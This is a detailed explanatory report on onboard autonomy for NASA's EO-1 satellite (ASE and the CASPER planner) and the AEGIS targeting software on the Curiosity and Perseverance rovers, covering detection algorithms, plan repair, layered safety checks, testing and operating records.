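The rule needs the extreme category because the hottest pixels might fail the slope test. As a surface heats up, its emission shifts towards shorter wavelengths, so the upward slope flattens and can reverse. The extreme test accepts a falling slope if it is less steep than sunlight would produce, and it also requires a signal at 1.25 micrometres.

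Four pixels with invented values show how the tests work together:

| Pixel | L(1.25) | L(1.65) | L(2.25) | L(2.28) | G | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling lava | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 | Hot |
| Sunlit ground | 40 | 12 | 4.0 | 3.8 | −13.0 | Neither |
| Extremely hot surface | 70 | 100 | 92 | 91 | −14.3 | Extreme |
| Faulty reading at 2.28 µm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 11.1 | Neither |

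The faulty pixel has a steeper slope than the cooling lava, and only the spike test removes it. Without that test, a single bad reading could look like an eruption, because volcanic activity typically fills only 5 to 30 of the 262,144 pixels that the software examines (Chien et al., 2005).

This small size also makes a summary practical. The satellite can send only a map of the hot and extreme pixels, with their readings in the 12 bands, which cuts the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The summary had a size limit (20 kilobytes in the early flights). If too many pixels qualified, the software sent only the first ones it had found, so summaries of the largest eruptions were the most likely to be incomplete.

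### Cloud, flood water, snow and ice

MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote the cloud detector, which compares six bands with fixed thresholds. In the early experiments it ran on every image. If it found clouds, the software could discard the image and request another attempt or a different target. The flood detector also relied on it to mask out clouds, and in ground tests clouds or heavy smoke could make flood detection fail.

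The University of Arizona's flood detector compares brightness at two wavelengths. Water absorbs near-infrared light much more strongly than green light, so dividing the brightness at 0.55 micrometres by that at 0.86 gives a high value over clear water. Mud weakens the contrast, so the developers wrote a second version that divides the brightness at 0.99 micrometres by that at 0.86. Together, the two versions were meant to cover a range of sediment loads.

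For snow and ice, Arizona State University's classifier sorts pixels into snow, water, ice and land. One of its measures is a snow index:

(L(0.56) − L(1.65)) / (L(0.56) + L(1.65))

Snow is bright in green light and dark at 1.65 micrometres. A snowy pixel with values of 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.78, while bare soil with 0.2 and 0.3 scores −0.2. (These values are again invented.)

### Hand-written and learned classifiers

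Scientists wrote the rules for detecting heat, clouds and floods by hand. For snow and ice, EO-1 flew both a hand-written classifier and one trained on labelled images. *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft* (Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2006) describes how each was developed.

An expert built the hand-written classifier by picking 175 sample pixels of snow, water, ice, land and cloud, plotting their spectra in a spreadsheet and looking for ratios and thresholds that separated them. The expert then ran the rules on whole images, found the areas they misclassified and added another rule to fix the worst mistakes. After several rounds, the classifier had twenty steps and used seven bands. This took a lot of time, which was one reason to try machine learning.

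The developers trained three alternatives. An expert had labelled 100 images, and they used half for training and half for testing.

- A search program tried all 11,175 possible ratios between 150 usable bands and kept the best ratio and threshold for each class. Its first rule labels a pixel as water if band 16 divided by band 36 is above 1.42.
- A decision tree compared 11 individual bands with thresholds. It tended to confuse land with cloud, so the developers added a second tree to separate those two.
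- A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates labelled examples, used the same 11 bands. For each class it multiplies every band by a learned weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

The more flexible form of support vector machine would have been far too slow on EO-1, because its running time grows with the number of training examples it keeps. The simple form needs only 11 multiplications and 11 additions per class, but it needs every band. If a band is missing, the software leaves the pixel unclassified, which happened to about 1% of pixels in a typical image.

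On the test images, the support vector machine did slightly better than the hand-written rules, and both beat the other two classifiers. A year earlier, Chien and colleagues had reported that the ratio search matched the expert's rules. Only the hand-written rules and the support vector machine went to EO-1. The comparison measured agreement with human labels, so although training the support vector machine replaced writing rules, it still depended on people to choose the classes and on how the expert had labeled the images.

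### How a count of pixels becomes an event

After classifying every pixel, the software counts the pixels in each class. For a freezing lake, it divides the number of ice pixels by the total number of ice and water pixels. If this fraction rises from 0.1 in an earlier image to 0.6 in a new one, the lake has mostly frozen over. The heat detector compares the number of hot pixels with the number in a previous image, and the flood detector does the same with land and water pixels. Scientists set how large the result must be to count as an event.

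To compare counts, the satellite only has to store a few numbers from the earlier image. But counts contain no information about position, so if one lava flow cools while another of the same size breaks out nearby, the total stays the same and the software finds no change. If the two images cover different areas, the software could also detect a change that never happened.

### Two versions of the Mount Etna case

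The developers usually explained ASE with the example of Mount Etna in Sicily. The ground team sends up a prioritized list of places to monitor, and CASPER plans images of them. EO-1 photographs Etna, and the heat detector examines the picture. The papers then describe two different next steps.

| | Fresh lava | No fresh lava |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPL's validation report; Sherwood and colleagues | Send the image to Earth | Ask CASPER for the next highest priority target on the list |
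| Chien and colleagues (2005); Rabideau and colleagues | Ask CASPER for another image of Etna | Do not send the image |

A mission could use both versions, but they serve different purposes. In JPL's version, the satellite can look elsewhere if a volcano is quiet, so the software is searching through a list. In the other version, the software keeps observing an eruption it has found.

The orbit also affects how soon ASE can image the same site again or image another one. Another look at Etna would require an average wait of more than a day and a half, even with night passes, which doubled the chances to see a site. Another place on the list might come into view on the next orbit. In either case, the analysis and planning would usually take less time than the wait. Chien and colleagues wrote in 2009 that ASE could respond within hours instead of days.

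The test flights that JPL lists for 2003 and 2004 include both kinds of response, though not the Etna example, which was an illustration of the design. On 17 March 2004, the software ran the cloud detector on an image of Great Sand Dunes in Colorado and then retargeted the satellite to Port-au-Prince. Chien and colleagues date the first such response a few weeks later, in April. On 7 May, the software examined a night image of Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, with either Erebus or the Italian volcano Stromboli as the possible next target. SpaceNews reported that the software once detected heat from the lava lake on Erebus and reprogrammed the camera to take more pictures.

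### From a goal to a changed plan

Suppose that the Etna image shows no fresh lava. The science software sends CASPER a message with a new goal, which is to photograph the next target on the list. CASPER then has to turn one line into a series of activities:

1. It looks up when EO-1 will next pass the target and how the satellite must point. The ground team has calculated both and uploaded them in a table.
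2. It schedules a change in the speed of the reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. A wheel that passes through zero speed while the camera is recording can shake the picture, so the satellite sets the wheels spinning beforehand.
3. It adds the turn towards the target, the preparation of the instrument, calibration images and the image itself.
4. It adds a turn back to face straight down and returns the wheels to zero speed.
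5. It makes sure there is enough power and storage, and plans a later contact to send the data and clear the recorder.

The turns would normally depend on which way the satellite was already facing, and calculating them needed software that ran only on the ground. Rabideau and colleagues explain that the team solved this by having EO-1 return to the same downward position and reset its wheels after every image. Every turn then started from the same state, so the values calculated on the ground stayed correct whatever order CASPER put the images in. The drawback was some unnecessary movement when two targets came close together.

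The table of passes also limited how far ahead ASE could respond. The scientists wanted to tell the satellite to photograph an erupting volcano on its next five passes, or until the eruption stopped. But predictions of the satellite's position become less accurate with time, and two weeks ahead they could be wrong by a couple of seconds. A typical image lasted eight seconds and covered about 60 kilometres of ground, so a two-second error moved it by around 15 kilometres. According to JPL, the scientists therefore used a simpler pattern at that stage, in which the satellite took an image, ran a detector and, if the detector found an event, took one more image at the next opportunity.

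### Repairing the plan in small steps

Adding a new observation often causes a problem elsewhere in the plan. CASPER uses a method called iterative repair, which fixes problems one at a time instead of making a new plan from scratch.

CASPER first lists the conflicts, the places where the plan breaks a rule. It picks one and looks up the kinds of change that might fix it. It can move, add or remove an activity, or describe one in more or less detail. It makes one change, updates the plan and checks for conflicts again, since the change may have caused new ones. It repeats this until none are left.

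Chien and colleagues give an example in which two overlapping observations together need more power than the satellite has. CASPER marks the period when power runs short as a conflict. One possible repair is to delete an activity that uses power during that period. CASPER uses weighted rules of thumb to make choices such as which activity to delete. If the new plan has enough power but leaves a gap elsewhere, the gap becomes the next conflict.

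This approach suits a slow computer because most of the plan usually stays the same. Memory was an even tighter limit. A week on EO-1 contained about 100 observations and 50 ground contacts, and the observations alone consisted of about 7,800 activities. Planning the whole week in full detail would have required about 224 megabytes, but CASPER had 32.

CASPER therefore kept only a rough plan for the week and filled in the details as each observation approached. Chien and colleagues say in one passage that the detailed part covered the next day, and in another that it covered about six hours and used around 16 megabytes. CASPER deleted past activities to free memory. The developers also gave it a simplified model of the satellite, with only a handful of resources to track, so that it could finish a plan in tens of minutes. It ignored new goals due to start within 40 minutes, because there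 might not be time to repair the plan around them.

Because CASPER works in small steps, it stops when it finds a plan without conflicts, even though a better one may exist. It can also repair a problem that would have gone away by itself. On 31 January 2005, operators switched on the satellite's transmitter by hand for an unscheduled contact. A CASPER rule allowed the transmitter to change only from off to on or from on to off, so the next scheduled contact, which would have switched it on again, now broke the rule. CASPER resolved this conflict by deleting the contact. The operators soon switched the transmitter off, which removed the conflict, but by then it was too late to restore the contact safely. The team later deleted the rule.

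People on the ground could follow these repairs only in outline. After each step, CASPER recorded the type of conflict, the method it had used, the activity it had changed, and the number of conflicts before and after. This had to fit in a 248-byte packet, so CASPER left out the alternatives it had rejected and the rules of thumb it had applied. Engineers could replay the steps on a ground computer if they could recreate the starting conditions. They could also retrieve fuller log files, but this took extra work and they normally did it only when something had gone wrong.

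### When the new target competes with a planned one

The ground team settled most of the competition between observations before the satellite took the first image, although CASPER could in principle delete a planned observation to make room for a more important one. According to JPL, the response image had to be uploaded before the detector ran, and planners considered it with everything else during weekly scheduling.

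They treated the first image, the copying of data for analysis, and the response image as separate parts. If the first image did not fit, they dropped the whole sequence. If only the copying did not fit, they removed it and kept the first image. If the response image clashed with a ground contact or would overfill the recorder, they kept the first image and cancelled the detector. EO-1 then photographed the volcano as planned, but no onboard software checked the image for lava.

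The team could have dropped the whole sequence in such cases, but this left gaps in the schedule that other images did not always fill. They chose not to, which kept the satellite busy but made its responses less flexible. EO-1's ability to react to a new eruption depended partly on whether planners had found a free slot days before anyone knew about the eruption.

Conflicts between observations still reached the satellite occasionally. On 21 February 2005, CASPER tried to separate two overlapping images and left its plan in a state it could not correct. That state conflicted with every later image, so CASPER deleted them one after another. The mission lost eleven images before operators noticed that no data was arriving and stopped the software. Each deletion was a valid repair under CASPER's rules, but none fixed the original fault.

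### From plan to commands

SCL receives each activity shortly before it is due. An activity such as "take an image" starts a script, which sends the satellite's original flight software a series of commands of the same kind that operators send from the ground. Before each command, SCL checks that the satellite is in the right state, for example that the radio is in the correct mode. Afterwards, it looks for signs that the command worked.

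A test on 1 April 2004 shows how the planner and the executive worked together when a step appeared to fail. EO-1 had photographed sea ice at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. SCL wrongly treated band stripping as failed because a timing bug made its check time out. CASPER had scheduled an ice classifier immediately afterwards and a cloud classifier an hour later. It had already committed to the ice classifier and could no longer withdraw it, but SCL found no record of the stripped data and blocked the command. CASPER still had time to remove the cloud classifier from the plan, and did so. The data was there, so the satellite lost a valid analysis, but neither classifier ran without a record of its input data.

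### Choosing from a list

ASE chose between places that people had already named and ranked, whereas AEGIS has to find its own candidates among rocks that nobody has seen. ASE mostly used the image to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether there was fresh lava, and the answer determined whether the satellite stayed with a site or went on to the next one.

ASE could therefore discover when something was happening, but only at places scientists had chosen in advance. Even a request to photograph the area next to a flood, which the developers proposed as a way to find its edges, would have needed a pass time and pointing direction from the ground. Each listed target had a known location and a reason for being there, so a false alarm would normally lead EO-1 to photograph a place that some scientist wanted to see anyway. AEGIS doesn't choose from such a list, so it lacks this safeguard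 when it mistakes soil for a rock.

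## Permitted actions, safety checks and the tests before use

When AEGIS mistakes soil for a rock, the only harm is usually one poor measurement. ASE controlled far more of its spacecraft, and its developers added more checks and tested it for more than a year before they relied on it.

### What AEGIS can command

According to NASA JPL, AEGIS points an instrument on the rover's mast at the target it has chosen. The rover then runs an observation that people have set up in advance. The Perseverance team prepares this observation with the same tools it uses for targets it picks itself. AEGIS cannot drive the rover, move the arm or take a sample.

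AEGIS came from a research system that could change a rover's activities as well as find targets. Francis and Estlin describe tests in the Mars Yard, JPL's outdoor test ground, in which the software looked for features such as volcanic rocks while a research rover was driving. Other software then changed the rover's activities so that it could collect data on what AEGIS had found. The versions on Mars can search for targets but cannot redirect the rover.

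Even a single laser measurement uses hardware that a wrong command could damage. Francis and colleagues list the steps for SuperCam: the mast turns on both its axes, the instrument switches to its active mode, the focus mechanism moves and the laser fires. The beam is strong enough to leave small pits in a titanium calibration target, so it could damage the rover. If the telescope points too close to the sun, the light can damage SuperCam itself.

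### Two layers of checks on the rovers

Perseverance's flight software guards against both dangers. It blocks the laser if the beam would hit the rover or a safety margin around it. SuperCam can safely face sunlight when its focus is in a particular position, so the software blocks any command to point the telescope near the sun unless the focus is in that position. It also blocks any command to move the focus while the telescope is pointing near the sun.

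The rules apply to every command, whether it comes from a person or from AEGIS, and would be enough to protect the instrument and the rover. But when they block a command, the rover loses some or all of the measurement. AEGIS therefore runs its own checks earlier, while choosing a target, and skips any that is too close to the sun or the rover. If the top-ranked rock is behind the arm, AEGIS can choose the next one and the team still gets its data.

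Francis and Estlin call the sun a surprising but real risk, even for an instrument aimed at rocks on the ground. The risk to the rover itself is more obvious. When AEGIS mistook Opportunity's deck cables for a rock, it did no harm because it controlled only a camera there, but Curiosity carries a laser. Estlin and colleagues explain that Curiosity's version removes every target whose outline overlaps the known position of the rover's body.

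Perseverance's version uses the actual positions of the arm and suspension when it chooses a target, so its result is out of date as soon as the rover moves. After a drive, the chosen rock lies in a different direction, and the line to it may cross part of the rover or pass close to the sun. If the arm moves, it may block the laser's path to the rock. AEGIS therefore checks again at the time of the measurement, and cancels it if the wheels or arm have moved since it chose the target.

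Planners also have to keep drives and arm movements out of that interval. The onboard check would protect the rover from a planning mistake, but the team would lose the observation.

By 25 September 2024, AEGIS had selected 170 targets for SuperCam. Francis and colleagues report that none of its operations on Perseverance had triggered the rover-level protections. This is a good record, although it comes from the people who run the software. They do not say how often the inner checks removed a target that the rover would have blocked, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed and how much the record reflects most rocks lying in safe directions anyway. As a rough guide, zero events in 170 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 2% per target.

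The outer layer has never had to stop AEGIS, so the record also contains no direct evidence of how that layer would respond to it. Confidence in that layer has to come from tests and from its use with ordinary commands.

### What ASE could command

ASE could add, drop or replace observations and operate much of the EO-1 satellite to carry out those changes. It turned the satellite towards targets, opened and closed the instrument covers, started and stopped recording, scheduled radio contacts, chose which data to send and cleared the recorder.

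ASE sent commands to EO-1's original flight software through a program called the Flight Software Bridge, which *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes as a gateway. The bridge accepted a specified set of messages from ASE and turned each into the corresponding spacecraft command. This set was the nearest thing ASE had to a list of permitted actions. The flight software received the resulting commands as if an operator had sent them live.

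The operations team on the ground still calculated when EO-1 would pass each target and managed the momentum of its reaction wheels. According to JPL, managing the momentum was complicated because EO-1 had three wheels rather than four. CASPER could include wheel adjustments in a plan, but it did not manage the overall momentum.

ASE also had no component for diagnosing and repairing faults in the satellite. JPL attributes this to a shortage of money, while *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* attributes it to a shortage of computing power. In autumn 2004, EO-1 began running a separate diagnosis program, Livingstone 2. At that stage the program could detect faults in the satellite but not respond to them, and it did not monitor CASPER or SCL.

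### Four layers of checks on EO-1

Tran and colleagues define safety as "ensuring the health and continued operation of the spacecraft". To achieve it, they had each layer of software check the one above. CASPER checked requests from the science algorithms or the ground, SCL checked the activities CASPER planned, and the original flight software checked the commands from SCL.

The team chose the individual checks in a safety review. Specialists in each part of the satellite, such as power, navigation or the recorder, studied the commands that ASE would send and listed what could go wrong. For each hazard, the team looked for a safeguard at four levels and built every one that took a reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples:

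| Level | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Sunlight enters an instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations staff | Check that a switch-off command follows each switch-on command within the time limit | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the two commands together, within the limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
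| SCL | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Does not start a turn while the covers are open |
| EO-1's fault protection | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe state if it points near the sun with the covers open |

The time limit was 19 minutes for Hyperion and 60 for the Advanced Land Imager.

EO-1's fault protection could reject a dangerous command from any source, including the ground. It could also act without a command. If power fell too low, for example, it would switch off the science instruments and turn the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. The ASE team did not want to depend on it because it might not cover every hazard.

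Operators could also instruct the bridge to block ASE's commands, or shut down part or all of the software, but only during a radio contact. Tran and colleagues give eight contacts a day for a typical satellite in low orbit, and JPL gives about five for EO-1, each lasting 10 minutes. Even with eight contacts, operators could reach the satellite for only 80 minutes a day. If a fault began just after a contact, ASE could run for nearly three hours before anyone could stop it.

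None of these layers checked the scientific value of an image. SCL protected data by preventing ASE from clearing the recorder until a download had succeeded. In July 2004 it blocked the command after an error in its own model prevented the download. But if the cloud detector misclassified a clear image as cloudy, ASE could delete it without breaking any of the rules that protected the satellite.

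### How independent the layers were

JPL's report fairly describes the design of the safety checks as "triple redundant", but the layers were less independent than that suggests. The team built the CASPER and SCL models of the satellite from the same operations documents and generated some of the duplicate checks automatically. If the team misunderstood how a component worked, both models could contain the same mistake. Such modelling errors were the most common type of fault in flight. The satellite's own fault protection was older than ASE and separate from it, so it was less likely to share these errors.

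To find these errors, the team gave CASPER past science requests and compared the resulting commands with those people had actually sent to EO-1. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might be missing a rule. The team also replayed recorded satellite data into a ground copy of ASE to check whether the copy tracked the satellite's state correctly. Staff from several areas of operations reviewed the comparisons. This method works well for commands the satellite has used before, but it is less useful for situations that never arose in past operations.

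SCL also lost some of its checks because EO-1's computer was too slow. Before each command, it checked, among other things, whether the battery held enough energy and whether the command would pull the voltage too low. Sherwood and colleagues report that the first version had many more safety constraints. In tests, these delayed time-sensitive commands, so the instruments started late and stayed on too long. The team simplified the model to speed it up.

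For some time-critical commands, the team left out several checks. JPL acknowledges that SCL could then no longer issue "safe" commands and sent these much as the satellite's original command sequences had done. EO-1 was no worse protected at those moments than before ASE, since the planner's rules and the fault protection still applied. But the middle layer, which was supposed to catch the planner's mistakes within seconds, gave the least protection for these time-critical commands.

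### Testing ASE on the ground

Engineers can test a conventional command sequence by running it, because they know in advance what it will do. ASE wrote its own sequences, so JPL had to test how it behaved in many situations. The ground tests had to show that CASPER's plans were consistent with both the CASPER and SCL models, that SCL sent no command that broke the satellite's constraints, and that the models included the rules from the safety review.

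Each test case covered seven days of operations. The team identified 38 parameters that could vary, of which 22 described the state of the satellite, such as whether a cover was open, and 16 described the mission, such as how long an image lasted. Even with only two values for each parameter, one normal and one faulty, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion. A test run took two hours, so a single computer would have needed about 60 million years to run them all.

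JPL instead gave each parameter five values: the normal one, the two ends of an acceptable range, and two extremes at which failure was most likely. An image normally lasted eight seconds, for example, and anything from four to 12 seconds was acceptable. The team used these values in three kinds of test:

- Coverage tests changed one parameter at a time and kept the rest normal, which required about 150 cases. Others changed two at a time. The 38 parameters form 703 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, making 17,575 in total. Because every run sets all 38 parameters, it covers one combination for each of the 703 pairs, so a careful selection needs far fewer runs. JPL planned to use fewer than 100, with a method that engineers had used for Remote Agent, an onboard planner that NASA flew in 1999.
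- Random tests drew the values from a bell curve around the normal one, so that about 95% fell within the acceptable range. Some sets deliberately favoured the extremes.
- Environmental tests changed the satellite's state during a run. The simulator could return an unexpected reading after a command, or change a value at an arbitrary moment.

One program flagged crashes and broken constraints, and another checked whether CASPER had achieved the requested goals. The pass criteria included CASPER producing a plan in less than 30 minutes.

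The team had only two months for the tests and spent two-thirds of that time checking results and repeating earlier tests. JPL estimated that the remaining third allowed about 2,400 runs, but the report does not give the number completed.

The tests' lack of realism was probably a bigger problem than the number of runs. Most runs used ordinary workstations, which could test the model but not the timing. Only three of the testbeds had the same type of processor as EO-1, and these had no science instruments or real data recorder. Software simulated the missing parts, based on what the team believed about them. Testing pairs of parameters could not reveal faults in anything the simulator left out.

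### Testing ASE in orbit

The flight tests started with individual parts of the software. The cloud detector ran on board in March 2003, and SCL sent its first commands in May. In July, the satellite carried out plans that a copy of CASPER had produced on the ground, which tested the planner's output before the planner had any control. CASPER first commanded the satellite from orbit in October, starting with Hyperion's covers and a calibration image.

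For the formal validation, ASE had to meet four objectives five times each:

| Objective | What counted as a success |
| --- | --- |
| Plan and carry out a download within a week of a request | The data reached the ground |
| Plan and take an image within two weeks of a request | The data reached the ground |
| Decide which data to keep | The software kept or discarded data according to the result of a science algorithm |
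| Choose a follow-up image | The satellite retargeted according to the result of a science algorithm, at least once within 48 hours |

Before each flight test, the team ran the planned scenario several times on a ground testbed. They checked that CASPER's plan had no conflicts and that SCL's commands came on time and in a safe order. Afterward, they compared the satellite's logs with the ground results and investigated every difference.

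ASE met the download and imaging objectives in five tests in January 2004, after one failed attempt the previous November. The two objectives that depended on image analysis proved harder. JPL's log lists these tests from 2004:

| Date | First image | Follow-up image | Data deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 March | Great Sand Dunes, Colorado | Passed | Not listed |
| 25 March | Lake Mendota, Wisconsin | Failed because the first image was completely cloudy | Passed |
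| 1 April | Prudhoe Bay, Alaska | Failed because of a false time-out | Failed |
| 7 April | Stromboli at night | Failed because the processor reset | Failed |
| 29 April | Resolute Bay, Canada | Passed | Passed |
| 7 May | Mount Erebus at night | Passed | Passed |
| 12 May | Lake Monona, Wisconsin | Passed | Passed |
| 14 May | Mount Erebus at night | Passed | Passed |

In this log, retargeting succeeded in five of eight attempts and deletion in five of seven. The criteria required five successes and set no limit on failures. JPL's summary table also lists five retargeting successes, but it counts 25 March as a success and omits 14 May. The last four tests all passed, which suggests the fixes worked, but four tests are too few to estimate a failure rate.

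The criteria also did not require the science algorithm to be right, only that the satellite act on its result. In three of the five successful deletion tests, the team ran the heat detector on an image of a lake or sea ice, where lava was unlikely. This was a reasonable way to make the software reach a known decision and check whether the rest of the system acted on it. In the version that looked for cloud, the team replaced the deletion with a dummy activity so they could still download the image and check the detector's answer. The tests therefore provide good evidence that ASE could act on a result, but much weaker evidence that it would make good decisions about unfamiliar scenes.

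### Faults that only flight revealed

The flight tests exposed several faults that the ground tests had missed. In September 2003, during the first attempt to upload and test ASE, the team sent a harmless command to each part of the satellite. The Advanced Land Imager rejected its command because some fields were wrong. The simulated instrument had accepted the command because the simulator did not check a field that the real instrument required.

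In November, the recorder's processor reset while the satellite was taking an image. The processor was set to restart if a routine memory check didn't run every eight seconds. A higher-priority task introduced by ASE, together with the heavy work of recording an image, kept the check from running in time. Monitoring software on EO-1's main processor then switched the recorder off, which wiped the ASE code and its logs. The team could not reproduce the fault on the ground and found the cause by reading the code.

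This incident supports the decision to keep ASE off the main processor, because the satellite lost an image and a copy of the software but not its main control computer. The repair is less reassuring, because it relaxed one of the satellite's existing checks to accommodate ASE. After consulting EO-1's software engineers, the team stopped treating the memory check as critical, so a delay would no longer cause a reset.

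Other tests showed that the instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after ASE sent it. This was a large error for an eight-second image, and the team corrected it by having SCL send the command earlier. The ground testbeds had no instruments, so they could not have shown the delay.

The reset on 7 April happened when operators sent a routine command to clear some counters. ASE had been sending far more commands than the designers of the recorder's software had expected, and these commands had overrun a block of memory. ASE was out of use for several days. The ground tests had not included the routine commands used in a real mission, and the team concluded that future tests should imitate flight operations as closely as possible.

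In each of these cases, the simulator or the test procedure differed from the real mission in a way the team had overlooked, so more runs of the same tests would probably not have helped. JPL also states that ASE did not go through the full set of tests typical for operational software, because nobody had originally intended it to run the satellite full-time. In JPL's view, further testing and use later brought it up to that standard.

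### Curiosity's test rover and onboard checkouts

The AEGIS team had a more realistic place to test. JPL keeps a near-duplicate of Curiosity on Earth, the Vehicle System Testbed, where engineers can try software on real rover hardware. Francis and Estlin report that AEGIS worked correctly there, passed its checks for laser and sun safety, and ran alongside the rover's usual background activities, which mattered because AEGIS shares the main processor. They do not give the number of runs or the range of conditions, so this campaign is difficult to compare with the one for ASE.

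The developers had planned to upload AEGIS in late summer 2014, but it became part of Curiosity's flight software only in October 2015. The team then tested it on the rover in stages, giving it more authority each time. At first, AEGIS processed images and selected targets under various conditions. Later it could command more of the response to the targets it chose. In the last stage, it selected targets, pointed ChemCam at them and fired the laser as in a normal measurement.

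This order let people see what AEGIS would have chosen before it could act on the choice. The checkouts took several months, partly so the team could assess each round and partly because the rover had other work, including its study of the Bagnold Dunes in January 2016.

Two of the checkouts took place in early December 2015. On sol 1184, AEGIS searched a close-up from ChemCam's own camera, and on sol 1187 it searched a navigation-camera image. Each time, the rover collected ChemCam data on the top two targets without input from operators on Earth. Francis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that both modes had given "very positive performance results", but did not give success rates.

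The team finished the checkouts in February 2016, trained the scientists and operators, and released AEGIS for routine use in May. By then the team had reasonable evidence that AEGIS sent no unsafe commands under the conditions they had tried, but less confidence in the quality of its future choices. A rule that keeps the laser away from the rover works the same way on any terrain because the rover's shape is known, while the effect of a preference for bright rocks depends on the rocks and soil ahead, which Curiosity had not yet photographed.

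### Perseverance's restricted first version

For Perseverance, the team reused some of Curiosity's test results and added new tests in software simulations and on a near-complete hardware copy of the rover. Several tests on Mars followed between sols 383 and 442 (18 March to 16 May 2022). Francis and colleagues say detailed reviews accompanied these first operations but, as with Curiosity, they do not report how many runs passed or failed.

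The first operational version had only basic features and standardised commands. Matthew Brand, a SuperCam engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says it was nicknamed "AEGIS-Lite". The operations team used it for more than eight months before its replacement, "AEGIS-Heavy", entered service in February 2023. Perseverance's arm is at the front, so the check on the arm's position probably became more important once the new version was allowed to pick rocks there, although neither account gives this as a reason for the original restriction.

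The February version also let the team adjust the settings for choosing and measuring targets. This created more ways to set up a run badly, but it also gave scientists a remedy that no test before release could provide. If the standard preference for pale outcrop worked poorly on new terrain, they could change it in the next uplink plan.

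## Operating records of AEGIS on Curiosity and Perseverance

AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance by 11 May 2026, according to JPL's project page. Earlier totals come from the project team's accounts and from interviews, including one in Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves*.

| Rover | Date | Running total |
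| --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | 7 April 2017 | 54 uses |
| Curiosity | About June 2017 | About 90 new locations |
| Curiosity | March 2018 | More than 130 targets |
| Curiosity | 11 May 2026 | 596 targets |
| Perseverance | 25 September 2024 | 170 targets |
| Perseverance | 11 May 2026 | 293 targets |

One run of AEGIS can select several targets, so the number of targets can exceed the number of uses. AEGIS picked about six targets a month on Curiosity until March 2018 and a little under five a month after that. On Perseverance it has picked about six a month throughout. The pace depends heavily on how often each rover drives, so the slight decline on Curiosity does not necessarily mean that the scientists lost interest.

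Scientists' continued use of AEGIS is weak evidence that it chooses good targets. Raymond Francis told Government Executive that some scientists hesitated at first because they felt that human judgement should decide what a rover looks at. They could have left AEGIS out of their plans but kept including it. However, a run takes little effort to plan, and to be worth including, AEGIS only has to do better than the alternatives after a drive, which are a blind shot or no shot.

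### Asking for bedrock

The most often quoted figure for AEGIS is 54 uses in its first year on Curiosity. Emspak (2017), in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*, dates these uses from 13 May 2016 to 7 April 2017. Two of them were pointing refinement, according to JPL's press release of June 2017, so AEGIS chose its own targets about 52 times.

During that year Curiosity was crossing the Murray formation, a banded mudstone that may have settled out of ancient lakes. The scientists mostly wanted to know whether its chemistry changed over time, as this could reveal changes in the water. They therefore needed to measure the same kind of rock repeatedly along the route, which suited a program that applies the same preference at every stop.

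Francis described the target to BuzzFeed News as "light-toned rock outcrop as opposed to loose rocks or soil". AEGIS ran on sol 1400 (14 July 2016), when Curiosity had just driven 13 metres. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* explains that the team had set AEGIS to look for bright outcrop because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose. Within half an hour of the navigation camera taking its picture, AEGIS had chosen a rock and ChemCam had fired at a grid of nine points on it.

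The developers published the results in *Science Robotics* in 2017. *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017) reprints the abstract. Over the latest 2.5 kilometres of driving into unexplored terrain, AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with the about 24% the developers would have expected without it. Every observation produced usable chemical data, so the laser was evidently in focus even when it hit a less desired material.

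### Who counted the hits

The abstract, JPL's accounts and the press reports all omit who decided whether each target was the desired material and how the team arrived at 24%. If the developers classified the targets themselves, they were assessing their own software, although distinguishing bedrock from soil leaves less room for leniency than judging how interesting a rock is. ChemCam also takes close-up pictures of its targets, so another geologist could repeat the classification.

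The 24% is harder to assess because it is an expected rate, and the team did not test it by alternating AEGIS with blind shots. The team could have estimated it in at least two ways. It could have checked each AEGIS source image for what lay at the fixed position where a blind shot would have landed, which would compare the two methods on the same scenes. Or it could have used the results of real blind shots from earlier in the mission, but Curiosity took those on different terrain, perhaps with less bedrock or more. JPL's later baseline, for a longer period, is below 20%. This is a weak sign that the team worked out a new rate for the ground the rover had covered, which would favour the first method.

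Only a large error in the baseline would change the conclusion. Francis recalled that blind shots hit soil about half the time. Even if all the rest had hit the bedrock the scientists wanted, AEGIS would still have nearly doubled the hit rate.

The sample is small, though. If the 93% covers about 50 choices, AEGIS missed on about three, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the runs were independent, and many of them took place on similar ground.

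It is also unclear whether the percentage counts runs that returned no target. Unlike a blind shot, which always fires at something, AEGIS can decline to choose a target, so a success rate based only on measured targets goes up if the filters reject the difficult scenes. The record also leaves out stops where the team did not run AEGIS. Popular Science reports that the team skips it when the batteries are low or the rover already has too much data to send. There is no obvious reason why the rocks at those stops would be worse.

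### Bedrock is a low bar for a geologist

In the abstract and in Francis's descriptions, the 93% figure refers to the type of material AEGIS chose, not the specific target. Popular Science instead reports that AEGIS chose "the same target a human would have chosen" 93% of the time. In a scene with twenty patches of pale bedrock, AEGIS scores a hit by picking any of them, though a geologist might care a great deal about which one.

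Testing the stronger claim would need a different study, in which geologists choose their own targets from the source images and their choices are compared with those of AEGIS. *AI for Science in Space* argues that this comparison is fair only if the geologists get the same images and the same time to decide as the software. A geologist who has already seen the spectra, or the colour images that came down the next day, has information that AEGIS could not have had.

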